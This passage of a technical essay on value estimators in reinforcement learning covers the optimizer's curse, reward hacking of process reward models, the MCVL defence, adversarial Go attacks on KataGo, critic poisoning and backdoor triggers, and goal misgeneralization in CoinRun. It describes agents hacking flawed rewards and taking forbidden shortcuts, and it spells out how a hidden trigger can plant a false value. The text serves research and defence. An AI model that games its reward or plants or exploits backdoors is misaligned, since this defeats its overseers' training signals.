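The 2020 proofs cover tables, linear functions and some idealised networks, but not deep networks in general. Kumar and colleagues also had no good way to decide when to stop training, which is hard when nobody can test the policy. Golowich and Moitra showed in 2024 that, whichever algorithm is used, even a small mismatch between the critic's functions and the task can cause a much larger loss. The basic idea is still useful, including for agents that collect new data. For example, the 2025 correction to TD-MPC2 keeps the policy network close to actions that the planner has tried.

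### The optimizer's curse

People who compare investments or projects face the same problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, and this pattern remained after Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulations in 2007. This bias is the same statistical effect as the maximisation bias in Q-learning, applied to a final decision.

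Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. In the simplest case,

adjusted estimate = m + w(estimate − m), with w = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

where m is the average value of such options, σ_v is the spread of their true values and σ_e is the typical error of the estimate. Take m = 0.5 and σ_v = 0.5 in the three-action example. If the recorded actions have a typical error of 0.1 and the unrecorded one has a typical error of 1, the estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.5 become 0.98, 0.79 and 0.70. The best action now ranks first.

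If all three estimates had a typical error of 1, they would become 0.60, 0.56 and 0.70, and the agent would still choose the worthless action. Treating every estimate as equally unreliable reduces the disappointment but doesn't improve the decision. That requires identifying which estimates are unreliable, which neural networks often do poorly. Kumar and colleagues note that offline methods based on uncertainty estimates had generally performed badly because they needed those estimates to be very accurate. CQL avoids the problem by using a cruder signal. It lowers the value estimates of actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data.

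### Search guided by step scorers

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a language model's solution. A search program can generate several candidate steps or answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. If the reward model was trained on the success rates of sampled continuations, its scores are value estimates, and the search maximises them.

A larger search is more likely to include a good candidate, but also more likely to include a bad one that the scorer overrates. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and one answer in a thousand is a wrong answer that the scorer ranks above every correct one. The scorer ranks all other wrong answers below the correct ones. A search over N candidates then picks a correct answer if the candidates include at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which has probability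 0.999ᴺ − 0.699ᴺ.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 1% |

Testing the scorer on a few hundred random answers would probably not reveal the flaw. A search over eight candidates would look excellent, but one over thousands would almost always fail. Ordinary noise is less dangerous. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, a larger search still finds better candidates on average, although the scores exaggerate the improvement. So whether more search eventually makes the results worse depends mostly on rare, large errors.

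Recent measurements cover searches too small to show whether rare errors would eventually reverse the gains from searching. The Qwen team's 2025 comparison, in which a majority vote slightly outperformed both process reward models, used eight answers per question. The April 2026 ranking test by Shan and colleagues also stopped at eight candidate segments. Both critics it tested missed the best segment more often as the number of candidates grew, but they beat random choice by a similar margin with two candidates and with eight. The segments they chose didn't necessarily get worse, because the second best of eight may be better than the best of two. The segment labelled best was also not always the best one, because the reference values were averages of only 32 continuations, with standard errors of up to 9 percentage points.

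Rare scoring errors matter less when a developer trains the language model on the scores than when a program searches for the highest-scoring output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, in a simplified setting with a single prompt. It proves that if a proxy reward is wrong only for outputs that are very improbable at the start, training on it produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. An output's effect on the update is proportional to its probability, so an improbable output has little influence even if its score is far too high. A search has no such protection once it has sampled that output. The protection in training weakens over time, because the initial probability that the proof allows for the wrongly scored outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of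 training.

### Are value models resistant to reward hacking?

Shan and colleagues describe process reward models as highly susceptible to reward hacking. They argue that value models resist it because a value estimate is used as a baseline, which doesn't change the training objective on average.

When developers add step scores directly to the reward, a language model can raise its reward by writing more steps. Ten steps that score 0.8 each add 8 points and five such steps add 4, whether or not the final answer is correct. If developers use the same scores as baselines instead, the scores do not change the average update.

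The claim holds for baselines. It also largely fits the training in the paper, which sets λ to 1 so that the critic's later estimates cancel. The proof doesn't apply exactly, because PPO limits the size of updates and the advantages are rescaled. The protection covers only the critic's errors. If the program that checks final answers accepts a wrong answer, the language model can learn to exploit that flaw however good the baseline is.

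The claim is only partly true for bootstrapped targets. When λ is below 1, a wrong estimate for a later state can change which action the actor learns to prefer, as it did in the corridor. Training can therefore encourage a flawed step if the critic overrates what follows it. The critic can correct its estimate as new attempts show how often the step succeeds, but the actor may learn to favour the step in the meantime.

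When an agent maximises its value estimate, as the offline Hopper agent did, nothing cancels the estimate's errors. A generative critic that is safe as a baseline during training could therefore still be exploitable if someone used it to guide a large search.

### Using value estimates to reject experience

Opryshko and colleagues use an agent's value estimates to protect it from a flawed reward. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), adds a learned reward model to a standard agent and filters the new experiences the agent learns from.

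1. The agent takes an action and receives a reward. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience as usual.
2. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains one on the stored experience alone and the other on the stored experience plus the new one, with the same number of updates.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison.
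4. If the policy that learned from the new experience scores at least as high as the other, the agent keeps the experience. If not, MCVL discards it and restarts the episode.

The score for a run of n steps is

R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂ₙ

where R̂ is the predicted reward at each step and Q̂ₙ is the critic's estimate at the end. In the simpler experiments, n was 30 and γ was 0.95, so the critic's estimate had a weight of only 0.21 and the score depended mainly on the reward model. Between checks, both networks continue to learn from accepted experience.

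In a small grid task called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards. It first trains in a safe version that rewards only this. The full version adds a cell at the bottom that gives 5 points each time the agent presses it, and the strategy that collects the most points moves the box down. When the agent first receives the 5 points, MCVL runs a check because the reward model predicted a different reward. The copy trained on the new experience learns to keep returning to the cell. The frozen networks have never trained on the bonus, so they give this policy a low score, and MCVL rejects the experience. In a control version where the agent could collect the bonus without moving the box down, MCVL accepted every experience.

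The researchers tested four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The robots' flawed rewards imitated tampering and sensor faults. Reacher, a robot arm, could earn a bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 steps, and Ant earned a bonus for hitting the ground hard while running fast. The standard agents, which used Double DQN or TD3, learned to hack the reward. Agents trained with MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the correct reward. Training the robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as standard training.

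In Tomato Watering, one of the seven successes, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL prevented hacking there only when the researchers gave the evaluator a simulator that tracked the tomatoes' true condition, which was information the agent lacked.

Opryshko and colleagues also compared MCVL with a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted policy, the kind of remedy Laidlaw and colleagues propose. They looked for a penalty strength that would favour the intended behaviour over both the hack and the trusted policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, a grid task with a switch that inflates the reward for moving rocks, they found no such strength in any of the ten runs. In Absent Supervisor, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut, they found one in either all ten runs or only four or five, depending mainly on how they turned the agents' value estimates into policies.

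MCVL depends on a sound starting estimator. If the estimator's scores are always within ε of the intended return, MCVL will reject any experience that would lower that return by more than 2ε. For example, if ε is 5 and the two policies are worth 100 and 89, the better one scores at least 95 and the other at most 94, so MCVL chooses correctly. But small errors add up over a run. At the settings above, a reward-model error of 0.1 per step and a critic error of 2 give an ε of about 2, so the guarantee covers only losses greater than 4. It also applies to each decision separately, so many small losses could accumulate.

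Without pretraining on clean data, MCVL agents hacked as much as ordinary ones. In Box Moving, 300 pretraining steps were enough to prevent hacking in all ten runs. For the robots, the clean data came from random actions, which rarely triggered the bonuses. This approach would fail if random actions often triggered the hack. MCVL also can't reject behaviour that its estimator already rates highly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. MCVL would have accepted that strategy if the reward model had learned to assign high reward to boosts.

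A simpler method than MCVL freezes the reward model after pretraining and trains the agent on its predictions, without rejecting any experience. This matched training on the correct reward in five of the seven tasks, so MCVL's checks were often unnecessary. But performance collapsed in Absent Supervisor. It also collapsed in one Ant run, where the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable. With MCVL, the agent optimises less strongly against the estimator, because it trains on observed rewards and the estimator only decides which experiences to keep.

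Unfamiliar inputs made MCVL's checks less reliable. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors shown in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change, MCVL detected harmful experience less consistently because the networks' reward predictions had become inaccurate.

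## Can an opponent make a value estimate wrong on purpose?

An opponent can search for situations that a value estimator misjudges and then steer the agent into them. In Go, this works even against programs that play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, although the attacker plays like a novice.

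### How KataGo picks a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The program then searches ahead.

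1. From the current position, it follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network estimates the chance of winning there and suggests further moves.
3. The program adds this estimate to the running average for every move along the line.
4. After a set number of repetitions, called visits, it usually plays the move it has visited most.

In step 1, programs of this type typically follow the move with the highest score on

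Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is its policy probability, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and the favourite move has Q = 0.95 and P = 0.6. Another move would save the game, but the network gives it a P of only 0.005 and, after one visit, a value of 0.90. The search will not try that move again until the position has had about 800 visits. If the second visit also returns 0.90, the third comes after about 1,500. Search can therefore correct the network's errors, but most of its visits go to moves the network rates highly.

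### How the attacker learned

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attacker in games against frozen copies of KataGo, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. When the attacker searched ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began with random weights and played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest one with increasing amounts of search.

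The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. KataGo's value estimate after its last move was always above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. The attacker's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge such positions if it has trained on them.

Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule against early passing and repeated the training. The second attacker, which used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, found a different weakness. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

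| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### A game KataGo should have won

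A Go expert on the team analysed one game in detail. KataGo, playing black with 1,600 visits per move, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began building a small group that looked dead (unable to avoid capture). From move 74, it used those stones to surround a large black group over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the black group with a move that even someone with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the group and the game.

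KataGo's early estimate was a reasonable judgement of the position, since a strong human would also have had a large advantage. But it was wrong about the result, because KataGo had learned its values from games against itself. Later in such games, the estimate is wrong about the position too. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

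### Groups that form a loop

The captured group curved around and connected to itself, forming a loop. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that Go programs misjudge such loops, and he explains a possible reason in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by checking who controls the four points diagonal to it. That shortcut fails for loops, where two apparently false eyes can keep a group alive. Loops are rare in self-play, so the network probably extrapolates from ordinary groups.

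Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop mattered by changing one or two stones to break it. The changes barely affected the score and did not affect the best move or which groups were safe, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. This is good evidence that the loop triggers the error, though it doesn't explain how the network computes the wrong value.

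Two other programs that top professionals almost never beat share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The team's Go expert learned the strategy from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He could win even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

### Why more search was not enough

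More search helps KataGo find winning moves. The expert selected ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. With 50,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in five of them, and with 500,000 it did so in eight.

However, the attacker can set deeper traps. When it trained against a version of KataGo that searched more, the average distance between KataGo's last chance and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. If each turn offers just five plausible moves, there are about 16,000 possible sequences of six moves and 390,000 of eight. The network's estimates stay confident and wrong until a sequence gets close to the capture, and the search averages them. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games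 it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Defences since 2024

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops. The original attacker soon stopped winning against new versions that used even a little search. But after the attacker trained further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version with 4,096 visits.

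Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was this training on hand-picked positions, which Wu had since expanded. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information mainly between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The 27% figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

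| Defence | Attacker | Visits by defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | New loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | New loop attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
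| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defended programs lost to loop attacks. In a different attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. More search counters the gift attack more easily than it counters loop attacks.

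The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But it did not generalise well to new variations on the loop, even ones that would look similar to a human. The transformer result suggests that convolution is not the root cause of the vulnerability, although that program was weaker than KataGo overall.

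*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two network types. On 24 games from the original attack, the combined design lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This improvement was measured on known attacks, which had already proved the easiest to stop.

Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many combinations of loop size, eyes and neighbouring groups to cover with examples. KataGo's developers adopted a stronger network for self-play in April 2026. They have also released transformer networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. Neither announcement reports a test against a newly trained attacker.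 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Go champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. His description resembles the loop attack, but the report includes no game records or program version, so it is weak evidence about the newest networks.

### Changing what the agent observes

The Go attackers made only legal moves. Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents instead altered the agent's observations, for example by slightly changing the pixels of a camera image.

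Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a value estimate. Suppose the estimate is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the estimate typically moves by about 0.01. But if an opponent gives each change the same sign as its pixel's weight, the estimate rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Testing with random noise would therefore miss this weakness.

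The danger depends on how the agent uses its value estimates. If the critic only helps to train the actor, changing the critic's inputs after training has no effect on behaviour. But if the agent uses the estimates to search, or picks the action with the highest estimate, a wrong estimate can directly change what it does.

Wang and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Lan and colleagues (2022) added two carefully chosen stones to the board, which made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. The stones barely changed the win rate that KataGo estimated with 800 visits, so they had not made the position much worse. Wang and colleagues consider the attack unrealistic because anyone who can place extra stones has easier ways to win, but the experiment shows that a small change to the input can mislead the program.

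Comparing a quick decision with a longer search would probably detect this manipulation, but it can fail against loop attacks because the longer search may be wrong too.

### Tampering with training data or rewards

An attacker who can alter training data can make the critic learn a false value. In the corridor from earlier, leaving by the side door earns 0.6 and walking on is worth 0.81. If an attacker changes the recorded reward to 1, the highest the system accepts, in a fraction f of the door's records, the critic learns a value of 0.6 + 0.4f for the door. The door then looks better than walking on only if f is more than 52.5%.

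A backdoor needs far fewer false records. The attacker adds an unusual mark to the state in each one, and the critic can then learn a value of 1 for the door when the mark is present and 0.6 otherwise. If one record in 1,000 has the mark, the critic's average error over all records is only 0.0004. The agent takes the door when someone shows it the mark and otherwise behaves normally.

Wu's repair of KataGo shows how much a small share of training games can change a network. He changed the starting positions of 0.08% of self-play games, and the original attacker then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version with 32 visits. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* reports that many of KataGo's value estimates shifted dramatically within two months, after the share had grown to a few tenths of a percent. Those games had genuine results and corrected the network, but false results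 could presumably distort its estimates of chosen positions with as few games.

Backdoors are hard to detect from prediction errors because a critic that has learned the false rewards fits the altered data well. A second critic trained on the same data would probably agree with it. Checking estimates against fresh returns from a trusted environment would reveal the error, but only if the test included the trigger. Inspecting the network is also easier when the trigger is known. Wang and colleagues found a few internal signals in KataGo that changed sharply when they broke a loop, but they already knew loops were the problem.

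### What an audit has to test

High average accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy in the worst case, because ordinary games rarely contain the positions an attacker looks for. The Go attacker created loops, or near-loops, even in the ten lost games the expert examined.

Auditors therefore need to train an attacker against the exact version under test, and train it again after every repair. They should also report how much computation the attacker used, because a failed attack may only mean that the search for a weakness was too short or started in the wrong place. After the nine rounds of defence, one new attacker stalled at a 4% win rate against the program using 4,096 visits, while another won 42% of its games when the program used 16 times as much search.

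## Do the actor and the critic learn the same goal?

An actor and a critic that train together on the same reward can learn different goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports this in an agent for the video game CoinRun, where the only reward comes from touching a coin. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of each level, while the actor simply moved right. A critic doesn't choose actions, so its "goal" here means the feature of the game that its estimates follow.

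### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points when it reaches the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

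The reward was correct throughout, and the agents earned little of it in the new levels, so this was not reward hacking. The training levels never separated "get the coin" from "go right". Going right is probably easier to learn because the same simple behaviour works at almost every step.

To define the failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the agent's sequence of states and actions. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R:

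p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

Here the sum runs over all reward functions R, and η(R) is the prior probability of each. The other explanation, with probability p_dev(τ), is that the agent was following a fixed rule without pursuing anything. Goal misgeneralization means the reward is low in the new situation and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average. These probabilities are hard to compute outside small grid worlds, so in CoinRun the researchers inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour.

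Other groups have reproduced the actor's failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a retrained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, little better than the 55.50% for a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right.

### Two tests that separate the actor from the critic

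In an ordinary level, an agent that moves right and an agent that heads for the end wall behave almost the same way. Langosco and colleagues used two tests to find out which description fitted the actor and which fitted the critic.

In the first test, on 950 images from the game, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. During training, reaching the end meant that a reward was about to follow. But if there is no coin there, the true value is close to zero unless the agent turns back, so the critic's estimates for those images were far too high.

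In the second test, the agent could pass through the end wall. An actor that had learned to go to the wall should stop there, while one that had learned to move right should keep going. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through in all 114 cases. If the cases were independent, the true rate of passing through is very probably above 97%. The actor was moving from states the critic rated highly to states it rated lower.

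The area beyond the wall was unlike anything in training, so the critic's low estimates there may be arbitrary extrapolation. The first test is better evidence that the critic had learned to value the end of the level, while the second mainly shows that the actor had not learned to stop there. Together they show the two components can learn different substitutes for the intended goal, but we can't tell from one game how often this happens.

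The first report of the CoinRun experiments had concluded that the actor and the critic both favoured the end of the level. In a single attempt at a level, the critic's estimate rose much more near the wall at the end than near the coin. The report also applied attribution methods, which trace a network's output back to parts of the image, to a network published with *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). In the new levels, these methods generally gave the coin no positive credit.

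A commenter on that report pointed out that the published network had been trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the test levels came from the later Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left corner. The test images therefore differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. The analysis also used the new levels to choose which internal signals to examine, so it could have missed a coin signal that still affected the value.

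These objections weaken the attribution results but have little bearing on the behaviour, because the researchers' own agents, trained on the Procgen version, ignored the coin just as the published network did. The two later tests don't depend on the published network either.

### Why the two can diverge

In these agents, a shared network first processes the image. Separate layers then turn its output into action probabilities for the actor and a value estimate for the critic, so the actor and critic can weight the same features differently.

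They also learn from different signals. Leaving out a small bonus for varied actions, PPO trains the actor to maximise the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)

The clip function holds ρ, an action's new probability divided by its old one, between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the actor's objective stops increasing once the probability of an action with positive estimated advantage has risen by 20% in one round of updates. The critic, by contrast, learns only to match its value targets.

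The corridor from earlier shows how the actor and the critic can learn different things from these objectives. Walking on is the best action in all three cells, even with the side door open, so the actor can learn to always walk on, regardless of its position. The critic must output 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for those cells, so it needs something that differs between them, such as the distance to the exit. If someone then adds a fourth cell beyond the third and removes the reward, the actor will probably walk on into the new cell, whatever value the critic gives it.

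Training doesn't push the actor and the critic to agree about that cell, because a disagreement about unvisited states doesn't raise either one's loss. The critic affects the actor only through any layers they share and through the advantages, which the training program computes only for states the agent has visited.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor should accept or reject a part based only on whether it is defective. If the agent always decides correctly, the value depends on how many parts are left. A good part and a defective one then have the same value when the same number of parts remain, so a network that kept only the information needed to estimate value could not choose correctly.

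They also measured this specialisation in Procgen games by comparing PPO agents that had separate actor and critic networks with agents whose actor and critic shared one. Compared with the shared network's features, the separate actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic's contained 35% more. The actor's features from two successive moments contained 23% more information about the action taken between them, and the critic's contained 48% less.

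A critic that relies more on the details of particular levels may be more likely to make errors in new ones. But Garcin and colleagues measured what information the networks contained, not which goals they had learned. When the actor and critic share a network, they specialise less, but their training objectives still conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features can become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

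### How much variety in training is enough?

The actor's failure in CoinRun was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the actor's behaviour, and more randomness helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then generalised to coins anywhere in the level.

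It is surprising that randomising 2% of the training levels was enough, because this gives the agent little incentive to seek the coin. An agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in about 55% of the randomised levels. If it could have reached every coin, it misses out on 10 points in each of the other 45%, an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per training level.

In other tasks, a small share of varied levels does not prevent goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied three grid worlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until levels that distinguished the intended goal from its substitute made up about 10% of training in two of the tasks, and about 1% in the third. They also proved more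 generally that, when returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy within ε of the best average return in training can still fully pursue the wrong goal if these levels make up a share of ε or less.

Their remedy is to train more on levels with high regret, which is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. In one of the cheese tasks, this prevented the failure when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. However, the method needs a good estimate of the best achievable return. In the keys task, one version estimated this as the highest return the agent had achieved in a level, and it did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely happened to achieve a high return in the levels that separated the goals, so their estimated regret was too low.

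All of these experiments measured the agents' behaviour, not their critics' predictions. Random coin positions should help the critic too, because they produce returns that contradict the rule that the end of the level is valuable. But the critic hasn't necessarily improved just because the actor behaves better.

### Recent measurements

Recent work on goal misgeneralization has also concentrated on the actor. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze and then retrained most of them to reach a second one. They tested 108 of these agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects. Training did not specify which object an agent should prefer.

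The choices were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

For about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, but one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents favoured colour. After training to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The substitute goal an agent learns therefore seems to depend on the details of the network and the task.

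Brown and Young analysed only their agents' choices, although each network also had a critic output. Comparing the critic's value estimates at positions beside each object with the agent's preference scores would show whether the actor and the critic rank the objects in the same order.

Recent tests of critics in unfamiliar situations have measured their accuracy, not their goals. Shan and colleagues found that their generative critic's lead over a standard critic was larger on unfamiliar problems. On AIME problems, which were harder than the training problems, its squared error was less than half the standard critic's. They suggest that the standard critic gets worse as the actor moves away from its starting point. The CoinRun tests remain the most direct evidence that an actor and its critic can pursue different goals.

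### Which component governs a trained agent?

The practical importance of such a mismatch depends on how the agent chooses actions after training.

| Type of agent | What chooses the action after training | Role of the value estimator after training |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (DQN) | The highest value estimate | Decides directly |
| Search or planning (KataGo, TD-MPC2) | A search that uses both a policy and value estimates | Decides in part |
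| DDPG, TD3 | The actor | Normally none, but the actor learned to raise the critic's estimates |
| PPO | The actor | None; developers normally discard the critic |
| GRPO | The actor | None; training uses no critic |

The CoinRun agent was trained with PPO, in which the actor alone chooses actions, so it ran through the wall even though its critic's estimate fell. The same network could behave differently if a developer kept the critic and added a search. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 just in front of the wall and 6 beyond it. The actor alone moves right, but a search that picks the position with the higher estimate stays in front of the wall. A language model trained with PPO could also behave differently if developers used its old critic to choose between possible answers. The argument that an agent's goals reside in its critic therefore applies more naturally to designs that use the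 critic to choose actions.

A discarded critic can still have a lasting effect, because it helped to train the actor. Garcin and colleagues found that the agent's observations contained more information about value when the actor and the critic had separate networks than when they shared one. The actor's objective did not directly reward collecting such data. The fraction of this information that the actor extracted from its observations did not change significantly, which counted against the explanation that the actor had become better at extracting it. They concluded that the critic had steered the agent towards experience that suited the critic's own learning. This bias generally made performance worse.

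## Can we see what a value network responds to?

Researchers can often identify which objects in a scene raised or lowered a particular value estimate. These explanations have exposed real mistakes, but they don't show for certain how a network will behave off distribution. The most detailed example is still *Understanding RL Vision*, in which Hilton and colleagues examined the CoinRun network that later became part of the debate over what its critic had learned to value.

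### Tracing an estimate to objects on the screen

Hilton and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. A single network takes a 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs ten numbers. Nine determine the action, and the tenth is the value estimate. Since only the coin earns a reward, the estimate amounts to the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted slightly for delay.

To explain a value estimate, the researchers used attribution to divide it among the 32 channels in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Each channel detects one pattern, wherever it appears in the image.

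Multiplying a channel's activation by the slope can fail to measure the channel's contribution. The slope is how much the value estimate would change if the activation rose slightly, so it is zero once the channel has had its full effect. Suppose a coin detector adds 0.4 to the estimate as its activation rises from 0 to 1, and nothing after that. At an activation of 2, the measured contribution is zero, even though the detector has raised the estimate by 0.4.

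Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues chose, averages the slope while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual levels:

attribution = activation × average slope along the way

In the example, the slope is 0.4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is correct. The attributions of all the activations in the layer add up to the value estimate minus the estimate the network would give if those activations were all zero.

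This still leaves one number for every channel at every position. To simplify the result, the researchers collected attributions from a few thousand game images and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a large table of numbers as a mixture of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern consisted mostly of a single channel. The researchers looked at the image patches where each pattern responded most strongly and labelled the pattern by hand, for example as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left".

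The finished display replays a game beside two coloured maps, one showing the objects that raise the value estimate (good news) and the other showing those that lower it (bad news). In one frame the researchers chose as an example, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution.

Some attributions had an unexpected sign. For example, a buzzsaw detector seemed to raise the estimate. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when objects usually appear together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the coin and long wall at the end of the level come into view. One network might add 1 point for each object, while another adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate as long as the objects appear together. If the coin appears without the wall, the first network adds 1 point and the second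 adds 3.

### Finding mistakes in the estimates

Hilton and colleagues also used the display to look for errors. They searched recorded games for unusually high or low advantage estimates, which occur when something unexpected happens or the critic's estimate is wrong. In two cases, the network had responded to an object that wasn't there.

In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The display traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which had activated the coin detector. In the other, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the grey-blue agent, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw detector. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the agent's image caused most of the drop. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

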